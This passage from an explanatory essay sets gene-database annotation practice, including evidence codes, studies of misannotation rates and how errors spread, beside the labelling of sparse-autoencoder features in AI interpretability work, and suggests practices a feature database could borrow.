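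The codes let other researchers choose which annotations to trust. *ScGOclust*, a tool for comparing cell types between species, leaves out electronic annotations in its recommended settings. The codes also help prevent circular tests. *How far can you borrow?* tested how well annotations from one species apply to another, and counted only experimental annotations as correct answers. Otherwise, it might have compared copied labels with each other. A test of machine-written feature labels has the same problem if its correct answers also came from a language model.

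The copied labels were still useful. Only 30 of the 111 species the study borrowed from had enough experimental annotations to use on their own. Even for those 30, using only experimental annotations lowered the average similarity to the correct answers from 0.68 to 0.42.

The Gene Ontology also withdraws terms. Researchers once identified the protein alpha-taxilin as interleukin-14, an immune signal, but later published a correction saying they had misread which part of the DNA encoded it. The project then withdrew all seven terms that mentioned interleukin-14. Over about three years, it removed 4,173 terms and added 768. When a withdrawn term has a direct replacement, a tag points to it, so software can update files that use the old term.

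Curators can also connect annotations in a causal diagram that shows how genes work together in a cell, with evidence for each part. In one diagram, ZNF410 switches on the gene CHD4, whose protein suppresses the genes for fetal haemoglobin. By July 2025 there were 1,571 of these diagrams. Labelled attribution graphs are similar, but each describes a single prompt.

### From an automatic label to a reviewed one

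A soybean protein that Schnoes and colleagues examined shows how evidence for a label can improve and how a mistake can survive review. Its record in GenBank, a public archive of sequences, labelled it glyoxalase I, an enzyme that helps break down a toxic by-product of metabolism. But its sequence did not match any of the researchers' statistical models of known enzyme families, including the one for glyoxalase I, though it did match patterns found in glutathione transferases, a different kind of enzyme.

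A published laboratory study showed that this protein was a glutathione transferase and that another soybean gene encoded the real glyoxalase I. The table shows how the Gene Ontology's codes would distinguish the claims.

| Claim | Basis | Likely code |
|---|---|---|
| It is glyoxalase I | The submitted label, with no stated evidence | None |
| It looks like a glutathione transferase | Its sequence matches known patterns | IEA |
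| It is a glutathione transferase | A laboratory test | IDA, after a curator reads the study |

Schnoes and colleagues found that the protein was also labelled glyoxalase I in Swiss-Prot, even though Swiss-Prot entries are reviewed. Marking the entry only as "reviewed" would have made the wrong name look more reliable, while a link to the evidence would have given readers a way to notice the mistake.

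### How often are the labels wrong?

Schnoes and colleagues checked 7,255 labelled sequences in four databases as they stood in about 2005. The labels placed the sequences in 37 well-studied enzyme families, which belong to six larger groups called superfamilies. The researchers tested whether each sequence matched the patterns of its superfamily and family, contained the parts needed for its supposed reaction, and scored highly enough on the family's statistical model. The table shows the average share of wrong labels in three of the superfamilies.

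| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |

In another superfamily, the average error rate was over 60 per cent in all three databases. In Swiss-Prot, the rate was zero or nearly zero for four of the six superfamilies. Terpene cyclases were an exception, with 4 per cent of labels wrong in Swiss-Prot, slightly more than in KEGG. Review seems to have helped a lot, but some of the difference may arise because Swiss-Prot favours proteins that scientists already know well.

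The measurements look sound. The researchers searched the literature for experiments that contradicted their verdicts and found only six cases among 1,155 supposed mistakes. Laboratory results published after their analysis agreed with it for 26 of 27 proteins. But the error rates cannot be applied to proteins in general, because the researchers chose families whose enzymes are easy to confuse with relatives in the same superfamily that carry out different reactions.

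About 85 per cent of the wrong labels in GenBank NR were more specific than the evidence supported. Software had placed a protein in a particular family when its sequence showed only that it belonged to the superfamily or resembled a neighbouring family. Schnoes and colleagues recommend labelling a protein only as specifically as the evidence allows, even though many labels would then be less informative. A feature labeller could follow the same rule. If the only evidence is a list of top activations, "strongest on passages about user interfaces" is safer than "represents user interfaces".

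### How errors spread

One bacterial protein was labelled "mandelate racemase", although its sequence suggested it was a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase. Eleven very similar sequences had the same label. Somebody probably mislabelled one of them, and software copied the mistake to the rest. An early mistake was often followed by later submissions of similar proteins with the same wrong label. Of the sequences studied, almost none of those submitted in 1993 were mislabelled, compared with about 40 per cent of those submitted in 2005.

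Labels can also lose an important qualification as they spread. "Mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" is the name of a pattern shared by proteins with many different functions. Some databases used it to label individual proteins without giving its source. Readers could therefore easily think it meant an enzyme that carried out both reactions, though no enzyme in that superfamily does.

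Software can also misinterpret a label that correctly expresses uncertainty. Enzymes have four-part numbers, and curators leave the end of the number blank when they know only the general type of reaction. *ENZYMAP* describes a study of 135 genes with such partial numbers in KEGG. The database had wrongly assigned 58 of them to specific reactions because it treated a shared partial number as a match. If a feature database let annotators mark labels as incomplete, software that used its data would need to treat those labels as incomplete.

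Few of the mistakes were corrected. When the researchers later rechecked 111 mislabelled sequences in GenBank NR, only three had a better label and one had lost its label. GenBank preserves what submitters wrote, so other people usually cannot correct a record. Records also rarely include the source of a copied label, so a correction to the original doesn't reach the copies.

It is unclear whether error rates have improved since 2005. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* describes the 2009 survey as still the most comprehensive. For this later study, researchers ran laboratory tests on 122 proteins from one little-studied class of enzymes, then used sequence comparisons to estimate that at least 78 per cent of the class may be mislabelled. This shows that serious errors remained in at least one class, but cannot show a trend.

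Newer software has not removed the need for review. When the Gene Ontology team tested language models on defining terms, some definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. The project also leaves out predictions from a recent contest for function-prediction software because they are not precise enough. UniProt does use a language model to name proteins, although *Biocuration Insights* warns that curators need to validate such predictions. Both policies make sense, because UniProt keeps unreviewed records in a separate section and the Gene Ontology aims to be a reviewed source.

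### Well-known genes get more attention

Researchers repeatedly study the same organisms and genes. Swiss-Prot includes proteins from 14,947 species, but 20 of them account for 21 per cent of its records, and another 6,083 have one record each. In the 2023 report, only about 68 per cent of even human protein-coding genes had a Gene Ontology annotation based on experiments. Evidence from related genes raised the share with a reviewed annotation to 82 per cent.

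The imbalance can reinforce itself. As Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder explain, software can label a protein more easily if it resembles one that somebody has studied, so familiar families gain more annotations while unfamiliar ones remain hard to classify. The same could happen with features if researchers mostly open pages that search results and maps already make easy to find. A database could show how many people have examined each feature, so that readers do not take an empty page as a sign that the feature is unimportant.

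### What does not carry over to networks?

Some of the methods that work for genes depend on facts about biology, and features lack most of the equivalents.

| What helps gene databases | The situation for features |
|---|---|
| Software can compare sequences exactly | Features in different dictionaries usually match only approximately, if at all |
| Shared ancestry gives a reason to copy labels | Separately trained dictionaries have no common ancestor, although a fine-tuned model descends from its base model |
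| Experts have reviewed records for decades | Language models write most labels, and few people correct them |
| Many enzymes have precisely defined functions | Researchers often disagree about what would count as a feature's function |

Ancestry matters most for copying labels. Two similar proteins often do the same job because both inherited it, and changes that broke the job tended to die out. Similar features in two dictionaries have no comparable history. A label can stop fitting even between a base model and its fine-tuned version, as the refusal features showed. The 2009 survey found that even related enzymes can do different things, so feature databases have reason to be more cautious about copying labels than protein databases.

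Features are much cheaper to experiment on than proteins. Nobody can test 200 million proteins in a laboratory, but software can test a feature label in seconds. At the price EleutherAI's researchers gave for detection scoring, testing 50 million labels once would cost about $294,000. Feature databases could therefore base far more of their labels on experiments than gene databases can, although a cheap test whose negative examples are easy to rule out would still miss many mistakes.

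Several practices from gene databases don't depend on sequences or ancestry, so a feature database could adopt them. It could give each label an evidence code, record separately whether a person has reviewed it, and link it to the label or test it came from. It could also keep withdrawn labels, with the reason for withdrawal and a link to any replacement. Schnoes and colleagues note that adding an evidence code takes little effort when someone first makes an annotation. Labelling software could add the code automatically to the labels it generates. Paying experts to review labels is the main expense, so a reviewed section would probably have to start very small.

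A feature database could also separate evidence about a feature's inputs from evidence about its effects. RegulonDB, a database of how the bacterium *E. coli* controls its genes, similarly separates evidence that a protein binds to a piece of DNA from evidence that the binding has an effect. *Flexible gold standards for transcription factor regulatory interactions in Escherichia coli K-12* describes these categories and the confidence level for each type of evidence.

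### Filing features under existing categories

Some interpretability researchers have used existing ontologies instead of inventing one for features. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) presents an atlas of features from Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. The researchers trained a dictionary for each of Geneformer's 18 layers and found 82,525 features that were active at least once. They then used software to compare the features with the Gene Ontology and four other biological databases, and 43,241 features (52 per cent) had at least one statistically significant match.

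A match of this kind resembles an electronic annotation. It shows that a feature is associated with genes that biologists have already grouped together, but not that the model uses the feature to represent that group. The remaining 48 per cent could be meaningless or represent something the databases don't include.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compares features of the image model DINOv2 with a hierarchy of object classes and scores how completely each feature covers a group in the hierarchy. In one late layer, 90 features that responded to several classes had a perfect score, including features for whales, warships and woodwind instruments. A score like this could help annotators choose between a broad label and a narrow one. If a feature responds to every kind of whale in the hierarchy, "whales" is a better label than the name of one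 species.

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, use features to connect ontologies that different people have built. They run each term through a language model, record which features are active, and give rare features more weight:

weight = log(number of terms ÷ (1 + number of terms that activate the feature))

With 1,000 terms, a feature active on 999 of them has a weight of zero, and one active on nine has a weight of about 4.6. The researchers compare this to searching DNA for a few informative matches while ignoring stretches that every genome shares.

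In one example, the task was to find the counterpart of "trainstation" in another database. Comparing the model's raw activations ranked the right answer, "RailwayStation", fifth. With weighted features, 93 per cent of the similarity between the two terms came from two features, one for railroads and one for stations. Weighted features beat raw activations on all 12 tasks with Gemma-2-9B, but unweighted features usually did worse than raw activations.

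This works because every term goes through the same public dictionary. The matching uses the features' activity, not their labels, so a wrong label would make the explanation of a match wrong without changing the match.
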